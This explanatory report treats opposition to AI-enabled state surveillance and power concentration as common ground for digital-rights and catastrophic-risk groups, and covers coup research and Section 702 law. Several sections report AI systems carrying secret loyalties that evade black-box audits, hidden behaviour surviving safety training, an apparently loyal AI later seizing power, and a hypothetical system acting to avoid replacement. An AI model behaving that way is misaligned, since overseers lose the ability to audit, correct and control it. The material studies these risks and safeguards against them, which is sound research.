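# Opposition to AI-enabled state surveillance and power concentration as common ground for digital-rights and catastrophic-risk groups

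## The two groups of campaigners and how AI changes surveillance

In AI-enabled state surveillance, governments use machine learning to identify people, track what they do and say, and decide whom to act against. Two groups of campaigners have reasons to oppose it. Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression and due process against state and corporate technology, and some have fought government surveillance for decades. Catastrophic-risk groups worry about large-scale or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that a few people use it to take and keep power. The two groups differ in their premises, funders and methods.

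### Digital-rights groups

The largest is the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is over a century old and works on far more than technology. According to the ACLU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it has 2,175 staff in 53 offices and took more than 200 legal actions against the Trump administration that year, 40 percent of them about immigrants' rights. Its national organisations received $554.6 million in the year to March 2025. Dues, individual gifts and foundation grants pay for the work, and the ACLU says on its *Financial Info* page that it takes no government money.

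The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are smaller and work only on technology. EFF gets most of its income from its more than 30,000 dues-paying members and less than five percent from companies, according to *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), testimony on EFF's behalf to a US House subcommittee. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows revenue of $3.0 million, about 45 percent of it from court awards from privacy settlements. EPIC takes no money from companies or governments. Access Now, which works internationally and runs a security helpline for activists, accepts both. Its *Funding* page lists $2.7 million from Sweden's development agency in February 2025 and smaller sums from Meta, Apple and Microsoft. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a policy organisation in Washington.

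These groups argue mostly from existing law. In the United States they rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and often requires police to get a warrant, and the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. In Europe they rely on human-rights and data-protection law. They typically act through lawsuits. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* lists cases against the government's monitoring of social media and against San Jose's automatic licence-plate readers, along with 46 briefs in other people's cases. EPIC is suing over access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to Treasury and personnel records, and the case can go ahead, according to EPIC's *DOGE Must Face Privacy Suit Over Access to Treasury, OPM Data* (2026).

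Much of the other campaigning is local. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *2025 Action Report* (2026) describes advocacy on license plate readers, phone location data and ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that police use to detect gunfire. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network in Brussels, describes a legal case against Meta and a city-wide billboard campaign against a package of EU deregulation.

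### Catastrophic-risk groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the main funder and publicist among them. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $26.7 million in grants to other organisations and $5.8 million spent on marketing and communications, nearly twice EPIC's total revenue for 2024. One donor supplied 99 percent of FLI's revenue. The accounts also record $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. On its *Finances* page, FLI describes a large 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin as partly an endowment, and says that it refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

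Encode AI, a small lobbying organisation, helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures or submit to audits. None of these laws is about police or intelligence agencies, though Encode also worked on a federal provision that requires a human to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Encode takes no corporate money. Its funders include FLI and the Heising-Simons Foundation, which also supports EPIC. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* also lists philanthropies linked to the billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and treats them as evidence of partisanship.

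Forethought does research instead of lobbying. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if donors allowed, for 13 to 16 staff. Forethought's best-known work on this subject is a report on AI-enabled coups, the most extreme form of what the next section calls an AI-enabled power grab. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and that governments should halt attempts to build one.

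Catastrophic-risk groups start from forecasts of what AI will be able to do in some years, whereas civil-liberties lawyers start from a statute and a client. The groups give most weight to outcomes that nobody could later reverse. This focus on the future largely explains the difference in method. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm or are about to, so nobody can sue over a coup that is only forecast. The groups therefore rely on research, publicity and pushing for new legislation.

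The two groups overlap. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, at 15, out of concern about algorithms in criminal justice. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews people in AI safety, that the fear then was that officials would defer to biased or unreliable systems. After the release of ChatGPT, the fear became that society was unprepared for systems that work very well. The underlying worry, that institutions gradually hand authority to machines, had not changed much. Encode's mission statement still mentions the erosion of individual liberty and AI escaping human control in the same sentence.

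### From collection to action

Bulk collection, which means gathering data on large numbers of people without individual suspicion, was already cheap before the current generation of AI. Phones report their location, companies keep the records, and agencies intercept, demand or buy them (later sections cover Section 702, the American law on foreign intelligence, and the trade in personal data). Agencies lacked the people to read, match and follow up what came in. As Guariglia told Congress, much of the protection Americans once had came from the high cost of tracking anyone and the impossibility of searching a past that nobody had recorded.

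At the collection step, AI mainly makes stored material usable. Face recognition turns footage that nobody had time to watch into a list of who was where, and speech recognition turns recorded calls into text. AI also reduces the expertise a buyer needs. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant? (2026)* tested 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, and ChatGPT complied with 33. One request, for a system to run face recognition on 500 camera feeds at once, looks like an ordinary engineering question. Building a working camera network takes much more than advice, so the result probably matters more for a small police force than for a large state with its own engineers.

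The next step is linking, which means finding the records in separate databases that belong to the same person. This is hard because names are misspelt, addresses go out of date, and photographs carry no identity number. Clerks used to resolve such cases by hand, or programmers wrote rules for each pair of databases. Machine-learning systems can score likely matches across all of them. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance, the AI company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of combining "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life" (quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*).

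Through inference, a language model can draw a conclusion that no single record contains. Guariglia gives the example of someone who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its posts on social media and has a phone that is near the building during services. A model could infer that person's religious association from these records, although nobody wrote it down and no judge found probable cause. It can also apply a plain-English question to every file, rather than just search for a keyword, as older systems could. Such an inference can be wrong, because a student who lives next door to the mosque and is writing an essay about it would leave much the same trail.

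The last step is action, such as stopping someone at a checkpoint, freezing a benefit, deleting a post or making an arrest. Software can do some of these alone. For others, it flags a person to an official, and Guariglia warns of "rubber-stamping", in which staff lack the time or inclination to check, so the system in effect decides. Arrests still need officers, which is one reason the next section covers how far AI could replace the people who carry out orders.

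### What a day's reading costs

*From Democracies to Autocracies (2026)* describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance, but notes that AI did not create authoritarian practices. A rough calculation illustrates the size of the fall for the part of surveillance that used to depend most on labour.

Suppose an agency already holds one day's messages from a million people, and each person sends and receives 40 messages of 25 words, or 1,000 words in total. An analyst reads 250 words a minute, takes another minute to write a note on each person, and costs $40 an hour including overheads. A language model processes text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words are about 1,333 tokens. Instructions bring the input to 2,000 tokens, and the note adds 100 tokens of output. This estimate uses the prices Anthropic charged for its small model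 Claude Haiku 4.5 on release in October 2025, which were $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Cheaper models exist, so the estimate is probably high.

| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per person | 5 minutes | 2,000 tokens in, 100 out |
| Work per million people | 83,333 hours | 2 billion tokens in, 100 million out |
| Cost per day | $3.33 million | $2,500 |
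| Cost per year | $1.2 billion | $0.9 million |

Reading the messages would take about 10,400 human analysts working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The model costs a quarter of a cent per person monitored, about 1,300 times less than the analysts, and at ten times the assumed price it would still cost less than one percent as much as they do. Storage, engineers and obtaining the messages would cost extra. End-to-end encryption, where it holds, prevents the agency from getting the text.

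The saving does not extend to follow-up. If the model flags one person in a thousand, the agency has 1,000 names to check each day, and spending two hours on each would cost $80,000, or 32 times as much as the reading. If the agency is looking for only ten people in the million, at least 990 people would be flagged wrongly. Cutting each check to two minutes would reduce the cost to about $1,300. Cheap reading therefore gives agencies a financial reason to adopt the kind of nominal review that Guariglia describes, and the people flagged bear the consequences of the errors.

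### The features that matter politically

In May 2025, Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, identified four technical features that help AI surveillance get past the constraints of liberal democracy. They are the intake of data on whole populations, "black-box" inference that nobody can fully explain, predictive automation, and real-time speed. (The paper's abstract has "no human in the loop" in place of speed, but the two go together, since nobody can review decisions made at that pace.)

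Each feature weakens a particular check. When a system collects data on a whole population, officials no longer need to suspect someone before looking. A court cannot easily test a score whose reasons are hidden. Prediction lets authorities penalise people before any offence. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities have used a platform that combines camera, Wi-Fi and checkpoint data to flag people as risky before they have done anything. Because AI surveillance is fast, judges rule on it after it is over, as when police scan faces at a protest and the case comes to court months later.

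That last example is from Britain, and most of the paper's argument concerns democracies. Barez and colleagues cite British and French laws on bulk interception, secret scoring of air travellers in the United States, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. These examples illustrate how safeguards can fail but don't measure how often they do, and the Dutch case also shows a safeguard working, because a court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020. Barez and colleagues leave open whether machine learning caused the recent international turn towards authoritarian politics.

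Their remedies are mostly technical. They want methods that limit what a database reveals about any individual, explanations of automated decisions that a court could verify, and tools for citizens, such as face-cloaking. They address the objection that safeguards may legitimise systems that ought not to exist. They agree that some uses may deserve a ban, but defend safeguards where a ban is politically impossible. Digital-rights groups that campaign for outright bans on police face recognition will find that answer incomplete.

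Catastrophic-risk groups also worry that the same technology could lead to entrenchment, in which a distribution of power becomes so secure that elections, courts, protest or defection can no longer change it. Protest and defection depend on people finding one another and making plans before the authorities notice. A government that uses AI to read everyone's messages every day can notice sooner, without employing 10,000 analysts, any of whom might object or leak. This would remove one of the ways such governments have fallen, although surveillance alone would not entrench anyone, since someone still has to act on what it finds.

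Both groups have reason to want limits on the same systems, digital-rights groups because governments are violating rights now and safety advocates because concentrated power might later become impossible to dislodge. It is unclear whether that is enough for them to work together, and on which campaigns. An alliance would also have to survive the safety advocates' own proposals, some of which would give governments new powers over AI.

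## AI-enabled power grabs compared with state abuse of rights

A government that reads everyone's messages still needs people to act on what it learns, and those people can refuse. Some catastrophic-risk researchers fear that AI will make those people unnecessary. That could allow an AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to gain control of a state or society without legitimate authority. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers the most extreme form, a coup, in detail. Researchers in the field had often worried more about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces coups as a risk that could be comparably important.

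### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. Most refusals are less dramatic, such as when an official delays an order, asks for it in writing or tells a journalist.

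Coup plotters do not need many supporters if everyone else stays out of the way. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar cites a coup by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. The rest of an army may hold back because its officers fear bloodshed or believe that the plotters have already won. Established democracies have almost no coups. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too, so plotters cannot rely on the rest of the army to stand aside.

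### How AI could remove that check

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In 2025, Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. It identifies three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

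A singular loyalty means that AI workers openly answer to one leader. Human staff are loyal only conditionally, but a developer could train an AI system to obey a named person. The paper does not predict this by default, because there would be pressure for government and military systems to follow the law. It treats vague instructions and haste as a greater concern. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Setting the priority in advance is also hard, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

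An AI system with a secret loyalty has been built to covertly serve the interests of one person or group, while the officials who deploy it think it serves them. The authors think the head of a leading AI company is the most likely person to build in such a loyalty, especially one who has already replaced staff with obedient AI systems. The executive could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until the armed forces adopted a version that had it. No human engineer would have to take part, so none could object or leak the plan. Military testers might miss the loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the company's, or because the company has not let them see the training data.

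Exclusive access could be dangerous even if the government uses no AI. A few people with far better systems than everyone else could use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, as companies automate AI research and perhaps as governments centralise it. Safety gives companies a good reason to restrict their most dangerous models, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. A mild version of this problem already exists. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected companies use it for defence. That probably reduced the risk from criminals, but it also let one company decide who could use the model to protect themselves.

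The risk factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI staff are openly loyal can order them to build secretly loyal products, and a head of state with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes four routes to a coup by military AI. A leader could command openly loyal systems, a developer could activate secretly loyal ones, or a group could hack other people's systems or secretly build its own robot force. The paper also describes a slower route, which is the closest to the concerns of digital-rights groups because abuse of rights is an early stage of the power grab. An elected leader fills the government with loyal AI, uses it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, targets opponents and gradually removes the checks on the office.

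### Forethought's mitigations

The authors want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone give an AI system a secret loyalty or bypass a company's security. These rules would go into contracts with governments and into model specs, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. The authors also want governments not to use AI for partisan ends, and no one person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations would therefore need approval from several officials, and possibly a court could veto them. More tentatively, the authors suggest barring autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and having an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation.

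To enforce the rules, independent auditors with access to the training data and code would examine models for hidden aims. Companies would divide the training work between teams, have several people review code, and store a digital fingerprint of each model so that later tampering can be detected. They would also log how people use AI systems and review the logs for signs of a plot. Digital-rights groups would have questions about the logs, because they would also contain what lawful users asked. Logging is much easier to justify for company insiders and military users than for the public.

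Other measures would keep power spread out. Companies would disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and share dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies instead of one. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers. Governments would avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other risks made it necessary (a later section covers such proposals).

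A leader who is about to seize power could cancel many of these measures. The authors accept this but argue that the measures would still help, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own and many people would take power only if an easy chance arose. The first reason looks weak for a state that can threaten or take over its suppliers. The second is better, since removing a safeguard takes effort and alerts other people.

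Training AI to obey the law also leaves gaps. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty may not itself be illegal. Someone has to decide what the law means in disputed cases, and if every AI system deferred to one committee, that committee could stage a coup.

### How a seizure of power could last

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours says that power could also become concentrated without a coup, for example if AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, or if people relied on biased AI advisers to understand events. Hadshar expects extreme concentration to be hard to reverse, however it comes about. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's policies after the dictator's death, and a regime that dominated the world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

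80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: foreign rivals, resistance at home and succession problems. Surveillance weakens resistance by exposing it early, and better lie detection would help a regime do this. The regime could also watch for groups at home or abroad that were developing competing technology. Surveillance would help much less with succession. To solve that problem, the regime would need AI capable of governing.

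A rough calculation in that profile puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent. The figure is low partly because the regime would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then last indefinitely. A national dictatorship that AI kept in power for 50 years would not count, and is presumably much more likely.

### Who acts, and what could stop them

When a state abuses rights, the officials responsible use or stretch powers they already hold. There is plenty of evidence for this threat, including the Xinjiang platform and the Dutch welfare-fraud system in the previous section. A country can often recover, since courts can stop a programme and voters can remove a government, but victims often cannot. Compensation does not give back years in a camp, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years without any AI. Courts, legislatures, data-protection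 regulators and the press can intervene if they are still independent.

A power grab also has human culprits, but they may be company executives as well as officials. Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence comes from past coups, trends in the AI industry and laboratory tests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to find the loyalty, and knowing the politician's name helped only a little. Checks of the training data worked better. A year earlier, Forethought had said that developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into AI. The new result is less reassuring, although the models were small.

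In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that defenders have structural advantages and recommends protecting models and training data from secret changes. Such protection probably works better against an outsider than against the chief executive of the company responsible for it.

Coups are already illegal, so the main legal problem is enforcement. Legislatures, auditors, military procurement offices and company boards could all prevent one, but they would have to act beforehand because they may have no power to reverse a takeover.

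An AI system can escape control without anyone intending it, although people built and deployed the system. Earlier experiments cited by Lamerton and Roger show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Researchers planted that behaviour deliberately, so the experiments do not show how often it would arise by accident. Operators can shut down a system that misbehaves in a limited way. If a system controlled the economy and the armed forces, recovery would be at least as hard as after a coup.

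A court cannot usefully punish software, so the law has to apply to the developer. The disclosure and audit laws that Encode supported do this to a limited extent. Regulators with technical staff could do more, for example by testing a model before a company deploys it.

A human power grab could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought warns that if a plotter used an AI system that only appeared loyal, the coup could succeed at first, but the system could then take power for itself.

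### Testing four safeguards

Suppose an interior ministry buys an AI system that searches citizens' records, recommends whom to investigate and controls a fleet of police drones. The minister could use it to find and punish people who attended a protest. The prime minister could use it to cancel an election and arrest the opposition. The supplier's chief executive could build a secret loyalty into the system before selling it, then use that loyalty to take control of it. Or the system could develop aims that nobody intended and act to stop officials from replacing it. The prime minister and the chief executive would both be attempting a power grab, but different safeguards would be needed to stop them. Nobody has tried these safeguards against a real AI-enabled coup, so the ratings below are judgements about how well each would work.

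| Safeguard | Minister punishes protesters | Prime minister cancels election | Chief executive takes control | System acts on its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant requirement | Strong | Partial | None | Slight at most |
| Limits on government use of AI | Strong | Strong if built into the system | Partial | Partial |
| Audits for secret loyalties | None | Slight | Strong with full access | Partial |
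| Several suppliers | None, or harmful | None | Partial | Partial |

Under a warrant requirement, a ministry must show a judge evidence about a particular person before searching that person's records. This would normally block a search for everyone who was near a protest. It would also slow a prime minister who needs a list of opponents, but only while the courts still have power. It would not restrain a company's chief executive. The US Fourth Amendment, for example, binds the government and not private companies acting on their own. An AI system with its own aims would not apply for a warrant either. Keeping the records encrypted until a court released a key would give slightly more protection, because neither the minister nor the system could then simply ignore the rule.

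Limits on government use could forbid the ministry to rank people by their politics, to let software impose penalties on its own, or to send drones against a crowd without several officials' approval. They cover more than a warrant does because they also apply to data the ministry lawfully holds. If the limits exist only in a statute, stopping the prime minister still depends on someone refusing an order. If the supplier has also trained the system to observe them, the system may refuse. Limits help against a disloyal or misaligned system by reducing what it controls, for example by keeping the ministry's drones disconnected from it.

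An audit for secret loyalties would not help the protesters, because the system is openly doing what the minister asked. It would help against the prime minister only if the auditors also checked for open obedience to one person. Against the chief executive, it is the most direct of the four safeguards, provided that auditors can see the training data. An audit could also detect unintended aims. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to favour audits, since they make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. However, if an aim arose by accident, there might be no doctored training examples to find, so the method that worked best for Lamerton and Roger could fail.

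Buying a drone fleet's AI models from several suppliers prevents one disloyal model from controlling the whole fleet. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 percent chance of carrying a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, the whole fleet has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. With three suppliers whose models each run a third of the drones, that chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the fleet is disloyal rises to 14 percent. The 1981 coup in Ghana needed ten soldiers, so a third of the drones might be enough for a coup. Using several suppliers therefore works only if the rest of the fleet can and will resist.

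The suppliers also have to be truly independent of one another. Forethought warns that if they all use one company's AI to design their products, that company could still subvert every system. Similar training methods could also give several models the same accidental flaw. But having several suppliers may make things worse for the protesters, because a ministry can replace a company that refuses to help with surveillance.

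Limits on government use of AI serve both digital-rights and catastrophic-risk groups best, because they protect people from present abuses and leave less for someone plotting a future power grab to take over. Warrants mainly serve digital-rights groups, though they also give some protection against officials who want to seize power. Audits and supplier rules serve catastrophic-risk groups, and digital-rights groups have little reason of their own to spend money on them.

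### Speculation and present victims

A digital-rights lawyer could object that coup scenarios depend on a series of guesses, while governments are already harming people. Work on those scenarios could take campaigners' limited money and legislators' limited time away from existing harms. A legislator who has passed a law on secret loyalties in AI systems may think the problem of AI and power is solved, even though the police can still track a protester's phone.

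In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar responded to complaints that such stories sound like science fiction and that armies adopt technology slowly. Hadshar accepted that extreme concentration of power would not be a great concern if AI never advanced beyond its current level, but did not find slow procurement reassuring. Hadshar argued that a military with little practice at vetting AI might adopt it suddenly under competitive pressure, and cited the Manhattan Project as an example of how fast a government can move when it fears a rival. Hadshar added that if one supplier were far ahead, only its own systems might be capable of checking its products, and they would be unlikely to be impartial.

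This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not show that money spent on preventing coups does more good than money spent on helping present victims. The scenarios also depend on a few developers or officials having much better AI than everyone else. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition and regulation might keep power distributed, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also warns that publicity could give power-seekers ideas. The lawyer's objection is strongest against audits and supplier rules, which do nothing for today's victims. It is weak against limits on government use, which benefit the protesters even if nobody ever attempts a coup.

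### What rights law leaves out

A catastrophic-risk researcher could make the opposite complaint, that rights law restrains the wrong people. Even a perfect warrant law would not prohibit a chief executive from training a disloyal model, and it would not bind an AI system that had escaped control.

Data-protection law binds companies, and digital-rights groups sue them under it, but those cases concern personal data, not whose orders an AI model follows. Still, the catastrophic-risk groups' remedies depend on rights law. If the law allows a ministry to track protesters, an AI system that obeys the law will help the ministry do it. If digital-rights groups win a limit on surveillance, such a system should refuse orders that break it. Forethought's plan also relies on whistleblowers, legislators from several parties and, where possible, journalists to notice a plot. A government preparing to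 seize power would have good reason to put those people under surveillance first.

Rights law also matters because it restrains officials, through measures such as warrants and limits on government use of AI. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a takeover by executives harder but a takeover by officials easier. If catastrophic-risk groups win more oversight without such restraints, they may only change who could seize power.

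## The left-right coalition against bulk surveillance

American campaigners have been trying to restrain the intelligence agencies through warrants and legal limits since June 2013, when newspapers began to publish secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The first story revealed a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. The records showed who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. The agency collected them under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Officials argued that everyone's records were relevant because the agency might need to search them later. The next story described PRISM, a programme that obtains messages from internet companies under a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign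 Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

### From Snowden to the USA Freedom Act

Within weeks Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have cut off money for the phone-records programme. The White House and the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives opposed it. The amendment failed by 217 votes to 205, with 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans in favour.

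In a January 2014 report, a three-to-two majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

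Congress had to act because Section 215 was about to expire. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those linked to a specific search term, such as a phone number. The House passed the act by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32, with 23 Republican senators and nearly all the Democrats in favour. The two sponsors of the 2013 amendment split over the act. Conyers supported it, but Amash voted against it because he believed it still authorised large-scale collection.

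The act left Section 702 almost untouched. The oversight board had judged that programme much more favourably, finding in July 2014 that its core was lawful and that it had produced valuable intelligence. The House voted in 2014 to stop agencies from searching Section 702 data for information about Americans without a warrant, but congressional negotiators dropped the provision from the final spending bill. Those searches have been the coalition's main target since then.

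### How Section 702 reaches Americans

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after learning that agencies had spied on civil-rights activists and anti-war protesters. The original law requires the government to show a special court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent before monitoring them. Section 702, added in 2008, removed that step for foreigners abroad. The House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Reauthorization 2023 Report* (2023) says the change came because many foreign targets had begun using American internet services. But in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026), Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for reform, told senators that the Bush administration had already been secretly collecting these targets' messages without court orders. She said it turned to Congress after journalists exposed the programme and the court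 balked at approving it.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want. The current topics are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the drug trade. The court approves the certifications and the rules for handling the data, but not the individual targets, who need not be suspected of anything. Agencies then give email addresses and other identifiers to American companies, which must turn over all messages to or from those identifiers. The NSA also scans traffic crossing the internet backbone for the same identifiers.

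The government therefore calls the programme targeted, unlike the old phone-records programme. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 349,823 targets, a fifth more than in 2024 and about four times as many as in 2013. The last public figure for the volume of data, from 2011, was more than 250 million internet transactions a year. Goitein estimates that the total is now closer to a billion, assuming it has grown roughly in line with the number of targets. The government has refused to estimate how many of the collected messages involve Americans.

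Suppose an engineer in Ohio emails a former colleague in Istanbul, whom the NSA is targeting because of a job in a foreign ministry. The NSA may collect both sides of the exchange and pass it to the FBI. A year later, an FBI agent investigating the engineer searches the database for the engineer's address and reads the emails. The agent would have needed a warrant to get the same emails from the engineer's email provider.

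Under the 2024 renewal of the law, the agent usually needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer first. A search for a politician or journalist needs the deputy director's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). All these approvals come from within the FBI, whereas under a warrant requirement the agent would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause. The NSA could still collect the colleague's messages, and agencies could still search for foreigners without a warrant.

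Reformers distrust internal approval because of the FBI's record. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and donors to a congressional campaign. Goitein points out that between 2018 and 2024 the law already required a warrant in a small class of criminal investigations, and the FBI never complied. This justifies the reformers' distrust, but it also shows that someone outside the FBI needs to check that agents obey a warrant requirement.

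AI could create another gap. The Congressional Research Service describes a query as entering a term or identifier, much as in an internet search engine. A warrant rule limited to searches for named Americans might not cover a language model that reads every stored message. To close that gap, the rule would have to cover any automated analysis that singles out Americans.

### The government's case against a warrant

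Defenders of the current rules say that agents are only looking at data the government already holds lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares this to the FBI getting a tax-fraud suspect's returns from the tax authority. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because for most other crimes federal law requires a court order before investigators can see a tax return. Still, most of the case law favors the government. CSIS notes that the FISA court has held four times that a query is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment.

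The main exception is the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident who pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes an appeals court's decision that a query must be reasonable in its own right, just as police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to search it. A district judge then held that searching Section 702 data for an American presumptively requires a warrant. The ruling did not help Hasbajrami, because the agents had relied in good faith on court-approved rules. Lawfare, a national-security law publication, stresses that no other court has reached this conclusion, and an appeal was pending in March 2026.

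The practical objection is that warrants would take too long or be impossible to get. FBI director Kash Patel has told senators that a warrant requirement would not work in real time. The director of national intelligence's office says that agents often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, before they have probable cause. The Hasbajrami ruling helps answer the objection about speed, because the searches took place over many months and the government could not explain how a warrant would have hindered them. The warrant amendment the House considered in 2024 also had an emergency exception.

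The point about probable cause is harder to answer, because a warrant rule would prevent some early searches, a few of which might have uncovered a real threat. Reformers accept this risk because police face the same limit in ordinary investigations. The risk is also smaller than it sounds, because agents could still read a foreign suspect's messages, including those to Americans, by searching for the foreigner.

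Supporters of the programme often cite its overall value. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on a warrant rule, which would not restrict that collection.

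The government also argues that the FBI has improved. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, puts the FBI's searches for Americans at 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein warns that the true total is unknown because the FBI failed to track searches made with one of its methods. If the figures are roughly right, they make warrants more practical, because judges would have had to consider about 20 requests a day in 2025, down from 327 in 2022.

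### The data-broker loophole

Goitein told senators that a warrant rule for Section 702 would achieve less if agencies could buy similar information. The US government buys personal data that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain, a practice known as the data-broker loophole. *Surveillance for Sale*, by Resch, quotes Jake Laperruque of CDT comparing this to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for permission to search a home.

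Much of the data comes from ordinary phone apps. Brokers pay developers to include code that reports a phone's location. They also collect data from the automated auctions for advertising space, in which an app may send a phone's coordinates and advertising ID to many potential buyers within milliseconds. Other firms combine these records and sell access. Resch lists the border, immigration and drug-enforcement agencies among the buyers, and the FBI has confirmed to the Senate that it is buying location data again, according to Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. (The Pentagon's demand to use AI on commercial data in bulk is part of a later section.)

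The legal basis for bulk surveillance goes back to two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they had given to their bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the phone numbers people dial. The two cases created the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that someone voluntarily gives to a company. The government later relied on *Smith* to defend collecting everyone's phone records.

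The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and people don't really choose to share them. But the case was about forcing companies to hand over records, and agencies reasoned that the ruling did not apply to records they bought.

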